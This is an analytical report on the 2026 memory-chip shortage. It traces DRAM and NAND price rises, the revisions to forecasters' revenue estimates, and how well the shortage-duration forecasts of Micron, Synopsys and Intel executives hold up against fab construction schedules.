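The example below applies the four quarterly price rises of 2026 in turn to a conventional DRAM chip that cost $100 in the fourth quarter of 2025. The second-quarter figure comes from TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026), published on 31 March. The third- and fourth-quarter figures come from a TrendForce table in Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026).

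| Quarter of 2026 | Rise on the previous quarter | Price of the chip | Status of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 93–98% | $193–198 | Result, reported in June |
| Second | 58–63% | $305–323 | Forecast, made on 31 March |
| Third | 13–18% | $345–381 | Estimate, published in early October |
| Fourth | 10–15% | $379–438 | Forecast, published in early October |

Under TrendForce's forecast, a chip that cost $100 in late 2025 ends the year at roughly 3.8 to 4.4 times that price. A buyer who mistook the 50–55% increase cited on CNBC for a full-year forecast would have expected to pay at most $155. Most of the increase came in the first half. The price had tripled by June, and the second half raises it by about another quarter to a third.

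Only the first-quarter input is a final result, so the other rows are less certain. The second-quarter forecast looks about right, since revenue grew 59.5% on slightly higher shipments and TrendForce cited a ZDNet estimate that Samsung's average DRAM price rose 50–60%.

The third-quarter estimate may be too low. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) forecast price rises of 13–18% on 3 July, and the October table shows the same range. The table puts the blended price, which includes HBM, up only 8–13%. For revenue to grow 24.5% with price rises that small, shipments would have had to grow 10–15%, but TrendForce had expected only modest growth. A shift toward more expensive products could explain part of the difference. TrendForce attributed the quarter's rise in contract prices mainly to additional orders for server modules that cloud providers placed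 after signing long-term agreements.

The average also includes products with very different price increases. In August, TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26* (2026) forecast a third-quarter rise of only 8–13% in phone memory prices, because phone makers had largely finished restocking. TrendForce expected Samsung, whose prices were already high, to raise them less than SK Hynix and CXMT if those two tried to catch up.

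### The Chinese reports of 80% and 40%

Some Chinese press reports gave much larger rises for the same quarters. On 21 October, Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a short wire item on a financial site, put the rise in DRAM contract prices at about 80% in the second quarter and 40% in the third, and forecast about 20% for the fourth. The $100 chip would cost nearly $600 if these rises were compounded with the first quarter's.

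The item does not specify which kinds of DRAM the figures cover. It describes TrendForce as quoting "multiple reports", so the figures do not appear to come from TrendForce's own price survey. Less than three weeks earlier, TrendForce's table had put the third quarter at 13–18%. The fourth-quarter figure of about 20% is easier to explain, because it matches the top of TrendForce's range for all DRAM including HBM.

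A forecast for a narrower product would not obviously explain the gap either. The most likely such product is server memory, but TrendForce's third-quarter forecast for server DRAM alone was also a 13–18% rise, according to Securities Times' *集邦咨询：预估第三季Server DRAM合约价将季增13%—18%*.

The Chinese figures are hard to reconcile with revenue if they are read as industry averages. If the average price of all DRAM had risen 80% in the second quarter while revenue rose 59.5%, shipments would have fallen 11%, but TrendForce reported that shipments grew. A 40% price rise in the third quarter would also imply an 11% fall in shipments. This check is not decisive, because revenue can lag behind newly agreed prices, as it did in late 2025.

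The 80% and 40% most plausibly describe what certain suppliers asked for, or obtained, on certain products. In July, Li (2026) reported in *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* that suppliers had signaled third-quarter increases of around 30%, and more than 30% for server modules and data center drives. That was already about double TrendForce's forecast. An opening demand of 30% or more could become a reported 40% for one seller's server memory, but no source confirms this, and the compounding example excludes the Chinese figures.

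### The year-end price and the yearly average

The $379–438 in the example is the forecast price for the fourth quarter. Someone who bought the same amount of memory each quarter of 2026 would pay less on average. Using the middle of each range, the chip would cost about $196, $314, $362 and $408 in the four quarters, for an average of about $320, or 3.2 times the late-2025 price.

The banks, though, compared 2026 with all of 2025, when memory was cheaper for most of the year. The chip that cost $100 in the fourth quarter of 2025 had cost about $68 in the third. If it also cost $68 in the first half, its average for 2025 was about $76, and the 2026 average is 4.2 times as high. The true multiple is probably a little higher, since prices were already rising in early 2025.

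| Comparison | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2026 over fourth quarter of 2025 | 4.1 |
| Average of 2026 over fourth quarter of 2025 | 3.2 |
| Average of 2026 over average of 2025 | 4.2 |

Citigroup's 88% was a forecast of the makers' average selling price, which rises less than contract prices, so revenue is a fairer basis for judging it than the multiple of 4.2. If DRAM revenue for 2026 falls between $637 billion, which assumes no growth in the fourth quarter, and $675 billion, it will be 3.8 to 4.1 times the 2025 figure. Allowing for 16–20% more bits, the average price per bit will have risen roughly 220–250%. Nomura forecast 46%, Citigroup 88%, and TrendForce, by implication, a little over 100%. All three correctly forecast a rise but underestimated its size by a factor of two or more.

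Two later forecasts of yearly price rises differed on whether DRAM or NAND flash would rise more. In April the research firm Gartner (2026) expected "annual prices" to rise 125% for DRAM and 234% for NAND flash in 2026. Goldman Sachs came to expect yearly rises of about 176% for conventional DRAM and 100–120% for NAND flash, according to Finviz.

### How the revenue forecasts grew

Like TrendForce, TechInsights had to revise its forecast. At the end of 2025 it expected memory revenue to grow 66% in 2026. Its next quarterly forecast, in *Component Price Landscape Q1 2026*, raised that to 207%. On 24 April, its *McClean Report April 2026* (2026) raised the figure again to 248%, or $706 billion. If the 2025 base stayed the same, TechInsights had roughly doubled its revenue forecast in about four months, from about $337 billion.

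On 29 May, TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026) raised the 2026 forecast by 61%, to $889.3 billion, and the 2027 forecast to more than $1.28 trillion. In August, Gartner (2026) raised its April forecast of $633.3 billion to $837.3 billion.

| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Memory revenue in 2026 | Memory revenue in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | TrendForce | $551.6 billion | $842.7 billion |
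| 8 April | Gartner | $633.3 billion | $748.1 billion |
| 24 April | TechInsights | $706 billion | not given |
| 29 May | TrendForce | $889.3 billion | more than $1.28 trillion |
| 24 August | Gartner | $837.3 billion | $1,075.5 billion |

In January, TrendForce expected the market to reach $842.7 billion in 2027. By August, both TrendForce and Gartner expected it to reach roughly that much or more in 2026, a year earlier.

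The growth rates in these releases are less comparable than the dollar amounts. In May TrendForce forecast DRAM revenue of $618.7 billion, which it called a rise of 303%. That implies 2025 revenue of about $154 billion, but its January release gave $165.7 billion. From the January figure, the rise would be 273%. TrendForce did not explain the change.

TrendForce raised its revenue forecast by a larger percentage for NAND flash (84%, from $147.3 billion to $270.6 billion) than for DRAM (53%). Its price forecasts moved the same way, and it expected NAND contract prices to rise 70–75% in the second quarter.

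The revised forecasts for DRAM now look too low as well. At the end of April, IDC (2026) forecast DRAM revenue of $418.6 billion for the year, but by TrendForce's count the industry passed that total before the end of September. TrendForce's own May forecast of $618.7 billion would be right only if revenue fell about 9% from the third quarter to the fourth, but TrendForce expects both prices and shipments to rise in the fourth quarter.

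Gartner's August forecast has the same problem. Gartner expected DRAM revenue to grow 246.6% and NAND revenue 371.9%. Those rates and its totals imply about $557 billion for DRAM, which leaves only around $113 billion for the fourth quarter after subtracting TrendForce's figures for the first three. The firms may count revenue somewhat differently, but their 2025 figures are too close for that to explain much. If TrendForce's May forecast for NAND flash holds, the whole market will come to somewhat more than $900 billion in 2026.

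TrendForce sells its customers a newer outlook for 2026 and 2027, dated 1 October. The public listing in its *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26* includes the title but no figures.

### Ordinary servers for AI agents

In May TrendForce gave AI agents as the main reason for its revision. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent calls the model repeatedly as it works through a task. The model stores intermediate results in what is called the KV cache, so that it does not have to recompute them for text it has already processed. The cache grows with the length of the text and takes up HBM and ordinary DRAM.

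Agents also increase the need for general-purpose processors (CPUs). The graphics processors (GPUs) in an AI server run the model, while the CPUs schedule the work, prepare the data and manage the memory. TrendForce reported that AI servers were moving from one CPU for every eight GPUs to one for every four, and that Nvidia's NVL72 system has one for every two. An NVL72 therefore has 36 CPUs for its 72 GPUs, compared with 9 at the old ratio. If each CPU comes with the same amount of memory, this quadruples the demand for CPU memory even though the number of GPUs is the same.

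Much of this work runs on ordinary servers without GPUs. In July TrendForce described general-purpose servers, which use standard processors and memory modules, as the main memory platform for AI agents. Later that month, TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026) put 2026 server shipment growth at 17%. By October processors were easier to get, which let cloud providers and server makers buy still more memory to go with them.

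Citigroup gave AI agents as a reason for its 7 January forecast, and TrendForce mentioned them in its 22 January release, mainly as a source of demand for data center drives. TrendForce also knew that cloud providers were buying general-purpose servers. But the January forecasts did not anticipate the scale of the demand, and even Citigroup, which had identified the right mechanism, badly underestimated the price rise.

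Agents also do not fully explain the second quarter, when TrendForce's forecast was furthest off. In March TrendForce said suppliers were using "catch-up pricing", raising the prices of products that had lagged behind others. Suppliers also kept cutting shipments to PC makers, which kept PC memory prices rising despite weaker demand. Both practices depend on suppliers' bargaining power, which agents increased only indirectly, by adding to demand for the same output.

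TrendForce estimated in July that DRAM supply would fall short of demand by only 1–2% in 2026. Even a gap that small can raise prices enormously when the biggest buyers will pay almost anything to keep their data centers on schedule. It also makes prices very hard to forecast from supply and demand, because an error of two percentage points in either is enough to turn a shortage into a surplus.

TechInsights' *DRAM Market Update Q2 2026* warned that demand models still largely left out humanoid robots and other machines that run AI on board, though it expected these to matter only later in the decade.

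Cloud providers' spending is partly circular evidence of strong demand, because some of its growth comes from the rise in memory prices. In May, TrendForce expected capital spending by the nine largest providers to grow 79% in 2026. By 25 August, in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), it expected growth of 98% for the major providers and estimated that memory would take 47% of their capital spending. A provider that buys the same number of memory modules at three times the price reports higher spending without adding any capacity.

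## Micron: a shortage beyond 2026

Micron's January forecasts were about how long the shortage would last rather than about prices. In December 2025 and January 2026, its executives said that memory would stay scarce beyond 2026, and one of them expected no substantial output from the company's next factory until 2028. The shortage has continued as they forecast, at least up to early December 2026. Micron now expects memory supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

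### Three executives and their dates

On 17 December 2025, Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, told investors that tight conditions in DRAM and NAND flash would persist "through and beyond calendar 2026." He also said supply would be substantially short of demand "for the foreseeable future". He blamed AI demand, HBM and longer construction times for cleanrooms.

Christopher Moore, a marketing vice-president in Micron's phone and PC business, was mainly answering complaints that Micron had abandoned consumers by closing Crucial, its retail brand. Zuhair, in *Micron Exclusive*, quotes him as saying that a new Idaho factory would start up in mid-2027 but would have no "meaningful output" until 2028, after customers had approved the chips.

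On 16 January, Micron's operations chief, Manish Bhatia, told Bloomberg that the shortage was "really unprecedented" and would last beyond 2026. He added that PC and phone makers had joined other buyers in seeking chips for delivery after 2026, according to the fuller text in The Star's *AI boom deepens global memory crunch*.

Mehrotra gave no end date for the shortage when he spoke to CNBC from Davos on 20 January. *Micron CEO Calls Memory 'Key Enabler' Of AI* (Sen, 2026) reports that he said new factories take a long time to build and, when asked about prices, said they reflect the value of the chips. He was answering as a seller, since contract prices of conventional DRAM nearly doubled that quarter without the chips becoming twice as useful.

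### Whether "beyond 2026" and "2028" conflict

The two dates do not conflict, because "beyond 2026" is only a minimum. A shortage that ended in February 2027 would fit it, and so would one that ended in 2030. Moore's date applied only to one Micron factory. In December, Mehrotra had given investors the same mid-2027 date for the factory's first wafers, so Moore added only the months between first wafers and useful volumes. In July, Mehrotra said production there would ramp up mainly in 2028, according to the Miami Herald.

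News reports turned Moore's remark into a forecast for the market. Zuhair wrote in a heading that shortages "Won't Improve Before 2028". TrendForce's *Micron Reportedly Sees Memory Crunch Through 2028* (2026) has "through 2028" in the headline but "before 2028" in the text, and the two can differ by a year. Tom's Hardware's *Micron addresses Crucial exit backlash* reported that the "drought" would last until at least 2028. Tom's Guide told readers to expect high *prices* until 2028, or until AI demand fades. It attributed the condition about AI demand to Micron, but the words come from Zuhair's commentary.

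Journalists inferred from Moore's remark that the shortage would last until 2028. The inference was reasonable, but it holds only if AI demand stays strong, other makers add little capacity before then, and existing factories cannot close the gap. Moore described one way to get more out of existing factories. A production line loses output each time it switches from one chip design to another, so Micron was asking customers to stop moving between memory sizes. The day after Bhatia's interview, Micron announced plans to buy an existing plant in Taiwan, where it expected meaningful DRAM output in the second half of 2027.

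### What Micron could see that outsiders could not

On the December call Mehrotra told analysts that "in the medium term" Micron could meet only about 50% to two-thirds of the demand from several key customers, according to the transcript in AllMind's *MU Q1 2026 Earnings Call*. He called the gap between DRAM demand and supply the widest Micron had ever seen. Tom's Hardware's *Micron outlines grim outlook for DRAM supply* applied the 50% to two-thirds figure to demand in general in its headline, and EMSNow reported 55–60%, a narrower range than Mehrotra gave.

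Micron also knew what customers wanted to buy in later years, which outsiders had to estimate from announced data center plans. It was negotiating multiyear contracts for DRAM and NAND flash with buyers in several markets besides data centers. Timothy Arcuri, an analyst at UBS, said on the call that he had heard of agreements in the industry reaching into 2027 and even 2028.

Micron had already contracted to sell its 2026 HBM, so it knew a year ahead roughly how much of its wafer capacity would be unavailable for conventional DRAM.

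None of this gave Micron special knowledge of its competitors' expansion plans, or of whether its customers' spending on AI would last.

### How the forecast moved during 2026

In February, chief financial officer Mark Murphy told an investor conference that tight conditions would last beyond 2026. He also said that moving to a newer production process yields less extra output than it used to, according to MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Says AI Memory Demand Still Outstrips Supply Through 2026*. Micron was relying on such moves for most of its growth until new factories opened.

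With its spring results in March, Micron raised its planned capital spending for the fiscal year ending in August from about $20 billion to more than $25 billion. It said the next year's figure would be over $10 billion higher, according to Bloomberg's *Micron’s Capital Spending Growth Overshadows Booming Sales* (2026).

In June Micron expected supply to stay constrained beyond 2027, rather than beyond 2026, according to Li (2026), in *Micron says AI memory shortage will outlast 2027*. It had also signed 16 "strategic customer agreements", the multiyear contracts it had been negotiating in December. The buyers included four large cloud providers and nine smaller automotive suppliers, according to Fortune (2026). Yet Micron assumed in its guidance for the next quarter that price increases would slow notably, according to Dolphin Research's *MU (Trans): Supply tightness to last through 2027*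 (2026).

On 10 August Micron told a KeyBanc investor forum that it could often meet no more than half of data center customers' demand. Sumit Sadana, Micron's business chief, said supply might be even tighter in 2027 than in 2026. Customers named DRAM as their main constraint, ahead of electric power and buildings, according to TrendForce's *Micron Meets Less Than Half of Data Center Demand* (2026).

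Micron said at the same forum that it was starting to moderate its price increases, which TrendForce found hard to reconcile with a tighter market in 2027. Part of the reason is that most of the volume sold under Micron's contracts has a price ceiling. Micron based the ceilings in the first 16 agreements on second-quarter prices. If half of a maker's chips have already reached their ceiling and the price of the other half rises 20%, the average price rises only 10%, however scarce the chips are. Since mid-2026, the pace of price increases has therefore been a poorer guide to scarcity than it was in January. Sadana also described the moderation as a choice to balance price against volume and product mix.

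On 30 September Mehrotra told investors that supply would be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028" than in 2026, and that Micron could not see when supply and demand would balance again. *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026) reports that Micron had already committed more than 75% of its 2027 output and that most of its talks with customers were now about 2028.

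| Date | Speaker | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 17 December 2025 | Mehrotra | Tight through and beyond 2026 |
| 12 January 2026 (reported) | Moore | No meaningful output from the new Idaho factory until 2028 |
| 16 January | Bhatia | Shortage lasts beyond 2026 |
| 20 January | Mehrotra | No date; new factories take a long time to build |
| February | Murphy | Tight beyond 2026 |
| June | Micron | Constrained beyond 2027 |
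| 10 August | Sadana | 2027 possibly tighter than 2026 |
| 30 September | Mehrotra | 2027 and 2028 much tighter than 2026; no end in sight |

The argument behind the forecast had also changed. In January, the obstacle to new supply was construction, which suggested that new factories would bring some relief in 2028. As late as September, Liang (2026) reported in *Micron* that meaningful new supply might not begin to arrive until 2028. Mehrotra now expected supply to be tighter in 2028 than in 2026, despite the new cleanrooms planned across the industry.

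Micron expected shipments of DRAM and NAND flash to grow by a low-to-mid-20s percentage in each of the next two years, according to Slashdot's *Micron Projects Tightening RAM Shortages Through 2028 As It Generates Record Profit* (2026). That adds up to roughly 50% over two years, and demand would have to grow even faster for the shortage to get worse. This makes the latest forecast less reliable than January's, because construction schedules are fairly predictable but demand for AI data centers two years ahead is not.

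### A seller's interest in scarcity

Micron's contracts help it gain when buyers expect scarcity. Sadana said that new agreements would have price ceilings in line with the market price on the day of signing, so a customer who expects tighter supply in 2027 has reason to sign early. The "take-or-pay" terms then oblige that customer to pay for the chips even if it no longer needs them. Futurum Group's *Micron Q3 FY 2026* described Micron as using tight supply to push a different commercial model.

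Micron can also help its own forecast come true, because it makes more than a fifth of the world's DRAM and the shortage will last longer if it builds slowly. On the December call, CJ Muse of Cantor Fitzgerald called its spending plans very conservative. Arcuri estimated them at 25–30% of revenue, below the 35% Micron usually aims for. Murphy replied that cleanrooms take time to build, but he also promised that Micron would "remain disciplined" and keep supply in line with demand. Construction time and deliberate restraint probably both limit its spending, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributes.

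Micron's later spending plans are evidence that it believes its own forecast. 鲍 reported in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%* that Micron plans about $25 billion of capital spending in the first half of fiscal 2027 and more in the second, mostly because of new buildings. The full-year total would be at least two and a half times what it had planned in December for all of fiscal 2026. Micron would be foolish to spend this much if it privately expected a glut in 2027. However, customers now carry part of the risk. They have made financial commitments of $32 billion, mostly cash deposits, which is more than Micron plans to spend in the first half of fiscal 2027.

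There is more reason to doubt the order-fulfillment figures than the spending. Only Micron can check them, and customers have reason to inflate their requests. Suppose a cloud provider needs 90 units of memory and expects each of the three big makers to fill only half of its order. It asks each maker for 60 units and receives 30. All three makers record that they met 50% of demand, even though the provider received all the memory it needed.

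TrendForce estimated the overall DRAM shortfall for 2026 at only 1–2%. The real shortage is surely worse than that, but a fulfillment rate of 50% does not mean that half the memory is missing. Padded or duplicate orders seem a likelier explanation for much of the gap between the two figures than the priority given to cloud providers, because Micron said in August that supply was tightest in data centers.

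Signed contracts are harder to inflate, because over-ordering costs the buyer money. By the end of September Micron had 26 agreements, some running to 2031, and about $150 billion of contracted sales still to deliver. In November Mehrotra said customers would not break these contracts lightly, according to *美光科技高管，释放存储短缺强信号* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. The contracts are good evidence that large buyers fear a shortage, but weaker evidence that the fear is correct, since the same buyers had been listening to Micron's forecasts.

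### What the later results confirm

Micron's revenue forecasts are the easiest of its claims to check. In December it forecast $18.7 billion, give or take $400 million, for the quarter ending around the end of February. Its revenue for the whole fiscal year was $133.2 billion, and subtracting the other three quarters leaves about $23.9 billion for that quarter, 28% more than the forecast. In June Micron forecast about $50 billion for its summer quarter and took in $54.2 billion.

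Micron's guidance was off by 28%, far outside the range it gave, which suggests that in December it was, if anything, underestimating the boom. This doesn't prove Micron was being candid, because companies often set guidance they expect to beat. But analysts underestimated the boom too. *Micron postQ* (Ansari and Garg, 2026) reports that Micron's spring results were well ahead of the analyst consensus.

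Micron's selling prices also fit its account of the market. Its DRAM prices rose about 20% in the autumn quarter of 2025, about 60% in the spring quarter of 2026 and by a high-teens percentage in the summer quarter. Its NAND flash prices rose about 30% in that summer quarter.

Micron's claims about HBM also held up. In December it expected to start ramping up HBM4 in the second quarter of 2026. Shipments for Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform began in March, according to S&P Global (2026).

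These results confirm that the market was at least as tight as Micron said. They aren't enough to verify the fulfillment rates, and they provide little evidence about when the shortage will end.

### The forecast in December 2026

For DRAM, "through 2026" has held so far by all three tests of a lasting shortage:

- **Supply:** Kota Nosaka, president of Micron's Japanese subsidiary, said in late November that customers were getting about 50% of the DRAM they requested, according to EconoTimes' *Micron Memory Japan President Says DRAM Market Will Tighten Further in 2027-2028*. Evidence from outside Micron points the same way, as the server maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise has reported lead times of more than 40 weeks.
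- **Rising prices:** TrendForce expects contract prices of conventional DRAM to rise another 10–15% in the fourth quarter.
- **Price level:** On that forecast, conventional DRAM costs about four times as much as in late 2025.

In December 2025, by contrast, the graphics card maker Sapphire said that prices would stabilize within six to eight months, or by August 2026.

Micron's forecast of a shortage beyond 2026 can't be checked until January 2027, but it looks almost certain to be right for DRAM. Prices would have to fall by about three-quarters in a few weeks to return to their late-2025 level. Micron's committed 2027 output is weaker evidence of a continuing shortage than it appears, because take-or-pay contracts would require buyers to pay even in a glut.

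Micron is most likely to be wrong about NAND flash. Mehrotra's forecasts cover storage as well as memory. TrendForce still expects NAND contract prices to rise 15–20% in the fourth quarter, but 第一财经 reported in November that TrendForce also expects a growing surplus, with contract prices falling from the first quarter of 2027. If that happens, the NAND shortage will end early in 2027 by the rising-price test, though prices could stay above their 2025 level for much longer. Mehrotra's prediction of a much tighter 2027 would then hold for DRAM at best.

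## Synopsys's CEO: a shortage through 2027

On 26 January 2026, Sassine Ghazi, the chief executive of Synopsys, told CNBC that the memory "crunch" would continue through 2026 and 2027. He said that most of the leading makers' output was going into AI infrastructure, that the industry had no spare capacity, and that a new plant takes at least two years to come online. The forecast has held for DRAM so far, but 2027 has not begun. Most forecasters outside the three big memory makers have since predicted that the shortage will end in 2028 or later.

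Ghazi's date was for the supply shortage, and some of the coverage went beyond what he said. The headline on Lee's report applies the date to price increases, but Ghazi said only that those were already happening. Lahiri (2026), in *AI Is Eating World's Memory*, wrote that "industry leaders" expected the shortage to last through "at least" 2027, but Ghazi is the only person in the article who gives an end date.

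### What a maker of design software can know

Synopsys makes the software that companies use to design chips, according to Stratechery's *An Interview with Synopsys CEO Sassine Ghazi About Designing Chips*. It also licenses ready-made designs for parts of a chip, but it does not make memory chips. SemiAnalysis' *EDA market primer* puts revenue from those designs at $1.7 billion.

Companies design a chip well before they manufacture it, so Synopsys gets an early view of which AI processors are coming. In July Ghazi said that "there is no chip today that is designed without Synopsys" (Fireside Alpha, 2026, *Synopsys (Sassine Ghazi)*). Even allowing for salesmanship, he is well placed to judge future demand for AI chips, and so for the memory that goes with them. He can tell much less from selling design software about how fast Samsung can equip a cleanroom. The two-year figure was common knowledge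 in the industry.

Synopsys has less to gain from a memory shortage than Micron, because it does not earn more when memory prices rise. It does gain when customers believe the AI boom will last. *Synopsys lifts 3QFY26 sales, raises full-year outlook* (Chang, 2026) reported that the company's quarterly revenue had risen 42.4% in a year to $2.48 billion as AI drove spending on chips. Part of that growth must come from its July 2025 purchase of Ansys, which makes simulation software. In September Synopsys (2026) announced a multi-year partnership with OpenAI. Ghazi therefore had more reason to overstate demand than to overstate how long it takes to build a factory.

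### Whether most memory was going to AI

The claim that AI takes most of the output is roughly right, at least by spending. Deloitte expected the largest cloud providers to invest more than $1 trillion in 2026 and cited a projection that memory would take about 30% of their data center investment. That comes to around $300 billion, or a third of a memory market of about $900 billion. TrendForce's August estimate, which put memory at 47% of the major providers' capital spending, would raise that share to about half.

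Cloud providers also buy memory for servers that do no AI work, which lowers the AI share, while other companies' AI data centers raise it. Ghazi was also talking about volume rather than spending.

### How a fab gets built

A new memory fab goes through five stages before it eases a shortage:

1. Builders clear the site, excavate it and pour the foundations. Micron broke ground in Clay, New York, in January 2026 and poured the first concrete on 9 July, more than a quarter ahead of plan, according to Micron (2026).
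2. They put up the building and its cleanroom, a hall with air so heavily filtered that dust cannot ruin the chips. In December 2025 Micron told investors that this stage was taking longer everywhere.
3. The owner installs and tunes the equipment. Micron plans to start this at its new Hiroshima factory in the second half of 2028, according to EconoTimes.
4. The fab produces its first wafers, and engineers raise the share of chips that work.
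5. Customers test the chips and approve them for their own products.

Companies usually announce the date of the fourth stage, but buyers benefit only after the fifth. At Micron's first Idaho fab, the gap is at least half a year, from first wafers in mid-2027 to meaningful output in 2028.

Deloitte estimates that the whole process, including scaling up production, takes three to five years. Ghazi's "at least two years" is compatible with this only as a bare minimum, and most new fabs take longer. In late January 2026, Micron broke ground on a NAND flash fab in Singapore and said it would produce its first wafers in the second half of 2028, about two and a half years later. The New York fab needs about four years from groundbreaking to supply. The plant that Micron agreed to buy in Taiwan needs only about a year and a half, less than Ghazi's minimum, because the building and its cleanroom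 already exist.

### What existing plants can add

Micron expected to ship about 20% more DRAM in 2026, mainly by moving to a newer production process rather than opening new buildings. It planned to use its newest process, 1-gamma, for most of its DRAM output in the second half of the year.

HBM uses up much of a 20% gain in output. Suppose a fab runs 100 wafers a month, and a new process raises output from 1 unit of conventional DRAM per wafer to 1.2. If all the wafers go to conventional DRAM, output rises from 100 units to 120. If the owner moves 10 wafers to HBM, they yield only 4 units at the 3-to-1 trade ratio. The other 90 yield 108 units of conventional DRAM, so buyers of ordinary memory get 8% more instead of 20%.

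The other quick ways to increase supply are to convert cleanrooms used for other products and to get more working chips out of each wafer. In *How long will the supply shortage last* (Hwang, 2026), MS Hwang, who covers memory for Counterpoint Research, expected interim relief to come only from productivity gains and cleanroom conversions. Shawn DuBravac of the Global Electronics Association, a trade group, expected better yields to help sooner than new fabs, according to SoftwareSeni's *When Will the Memory Shortage End*.

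In June, IDC (2026) called supply "more controlled than constrained", arguing that makers had learned from past gluts and were deliberately holding back output. If so, construction time only partly explains the shortage. But restraint fits 2025 better than it fits the makers' current plans, since Deloitte expects the three largest to raise their combined capital spending by nearly 340% between 2024 and 2027.

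### The schedule of new fabs

Planned fab opening dates can move earlier or later. Micron had expected its first New York fab to operate by 2029, according to an environmental filing reported by Tom's Hardware. It then moved about $1.2 billion of federal grant money from New York to Idaho, brought its second Idaho fab forward, and by December 2025 expected supply from New York in 2030. In July, the Korean reporter 박 (2026), in *4년 기다린 마이크론 뉴욕 메가팹…2029년부터 D램 생산*, again gave 2029 as the date for the first DRAM. Both dates could be right if the first wafers come out late in 2029 and useful volumes follow in 2030. Most of New York's output will come later. Micron (2026) plans to spend about $20 billion there by the end of the decade, out of more than $100 billion over twenty years or more.

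Shipments from the Taiwanese plant, in Tongluo, are now due to start in mid-2027, a quarter earlier than previously planned. That date comes from DoNews' *美光铜锣一厂DRAM出货提前至2027年中* (2026), a short item that the site labels as AI-generated, so it may be unreliable.

SK Hynix opened a fab in Cheongju, South Korea, in February 2026. The Verge's *The RAM shortage could last years* (2026) described it as the only production increase among the three big makers that year. According to Wccftech's *Memory Makers Rush to Build New Facilities*, SK Hynix has also moved the opening of its first Yongin fab from May 2027 to February or March, but it reportedly plans to start installing equipment only in the second quarter, after the fab opens. The same article forecasts that both of Micron's Idaho fabs will reach full output by the second half of 2027, but Micron's own schedule makes this impossible for the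 second fab.

Several other dates come from PC Gamer's *The three big players in computer memory are all building new factories*, which summarizes a survey in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. PC Gamer gives late 2028 for another SK Hynix plant in Cheongju, but it mistakenly places Cheongju in China, so SoftwareSeni's date of 2027 looks more reliable.

In China, the DRAM maker CXMT and the NAND flash maker YMTC were working on three new fabs in April. One was starting up and the other two were due later in 2026, according to Wccftech's *Memory Makers Will Only Meet 60% of DRAM Demand Through 2027*. Together the three would double the companies' output.

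| Project | Date in early 2026 | Latest date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micron, Idaho, first fab | First wafers in mid-2027 | Unchanged in July | Micron |
| Micron, Idaho, second fab | Operational by the end of 2028 | First wafers in late 2028 | Micron |
| Micron, New York, first fab | Supply from 2030 | First DRAM possibly in 2029 | 박 |
| Micron, Tongluo, Taiwan | Meaningful output in the second half of 2027 | Shipments from mid-2027 | DoNews |
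| SK Hynix, Cheongju, fab | Opening in February 2026 | Open | The Verge |
| SK Hynix, Cheongju, HBM packaging | 2027 | No newer date | SoftwareSeni |
| SK Hynix, Yongin, first fab | February or March 2027 | No newer date | Wccftech |
| SK Hynix, Indiana, HBM plant | Late 2028 | No newer date | PC Gamer |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek, new fab | 2028 | No newer date | PC Gamer |
| CXMT and YMTC, three fabs | One starting up in April, two later in 2026 | No newer date | Wccftech |

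Some of these projects add no wafers. The packaging plant in Cheongju, for example, will make HBM from DRAM chips produced elsewhere. For conventional DRAM, the useful additions from the big three before 2028 are the Cheongju fab, Tongluo, and the early output of Idaho and Yongin.

### Whether a two-year lead time means an end in 2027

If a fab takes two years to build, a company that decided in January 2026 to build one could not open it before January 2028. The lead time therefore supports the claim that decisions to build new fabs could not ease the shortage before the end of 2027. It gives no reason to expect the shortage to end then, and it does not rule out earlier relief from plants already under construction.

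It also leaves out demand. Suppose makers ship 100 units in 2026 and buyers want 105. Better processes raise output by 15% in 2027, and new fabs help raise it by 25% in 2028. The outcome depends on how fast demand grows:

| Yearly growth in demand | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Shortfall of less than 1% | Surplus of 13% |
| 15% | Shortfall of 5% | Surplus of 4% |
| 20% | Shortfall of 9% | Shortfall of 5% |

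The same fabs open on the same dates in all three rows. If demand grows 10%, the shortage is nearly over before the fabs make a difference, but if it grows 20%, the fabs ease the shortage without ending it. The numbers are invented, but they show how much Ghazi's forecast depends on AI demand staying strong.

A widely repeated estimate of the 2027 shortage is probably wrong as usually reported. In April, Wccftech and The Verge both cited a Nikkei Asia estimate that makers would meet only 60% of DRAM demand by the end of 2027. The Verge also cited Nikkei's figure that production would have to grow 12% a year in 2026 and 2027 to meet demand. These figures cannot both be literally true, because two years of 12% growth would raise production by only about 25%. Makers would therefore still meet 80% of demand if they didn't increase production.

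The 60% figure more likely describes growth, meaning that makers plan about 60% of the required increase, or roughly 7% a year instead of 12%. Wccftech's quotation from Nikkei supports this reading because it refers to the pace at which makers are raising production. Supply would then reach about 92% of demand at the end of 2027. An 8% shortfall is much smaller than 40%, but it is still serious in a market where TrendForce estimated a gap of 1–2% in a year when prices soared.

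### Later forecasts from outside the big three

ExcessChip's *Intel Warns Global Memory Chip Shortage Could Last Until 2028* (2026) reports that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told a Cisco AI summit in early February that the shortage would last until at least 2028. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* quotes him as seeing no relief until that year. This nearly matches Ghazi's forecast, since a shortage through 2027 would end at the start of 2028. Tan's wording fits the lead-time argument better because it dates only the start of relief. Intel also has little to gain from scarce memory, which makes the PCs that use its processors more expensive, though it could blame a shortage for weak sales.

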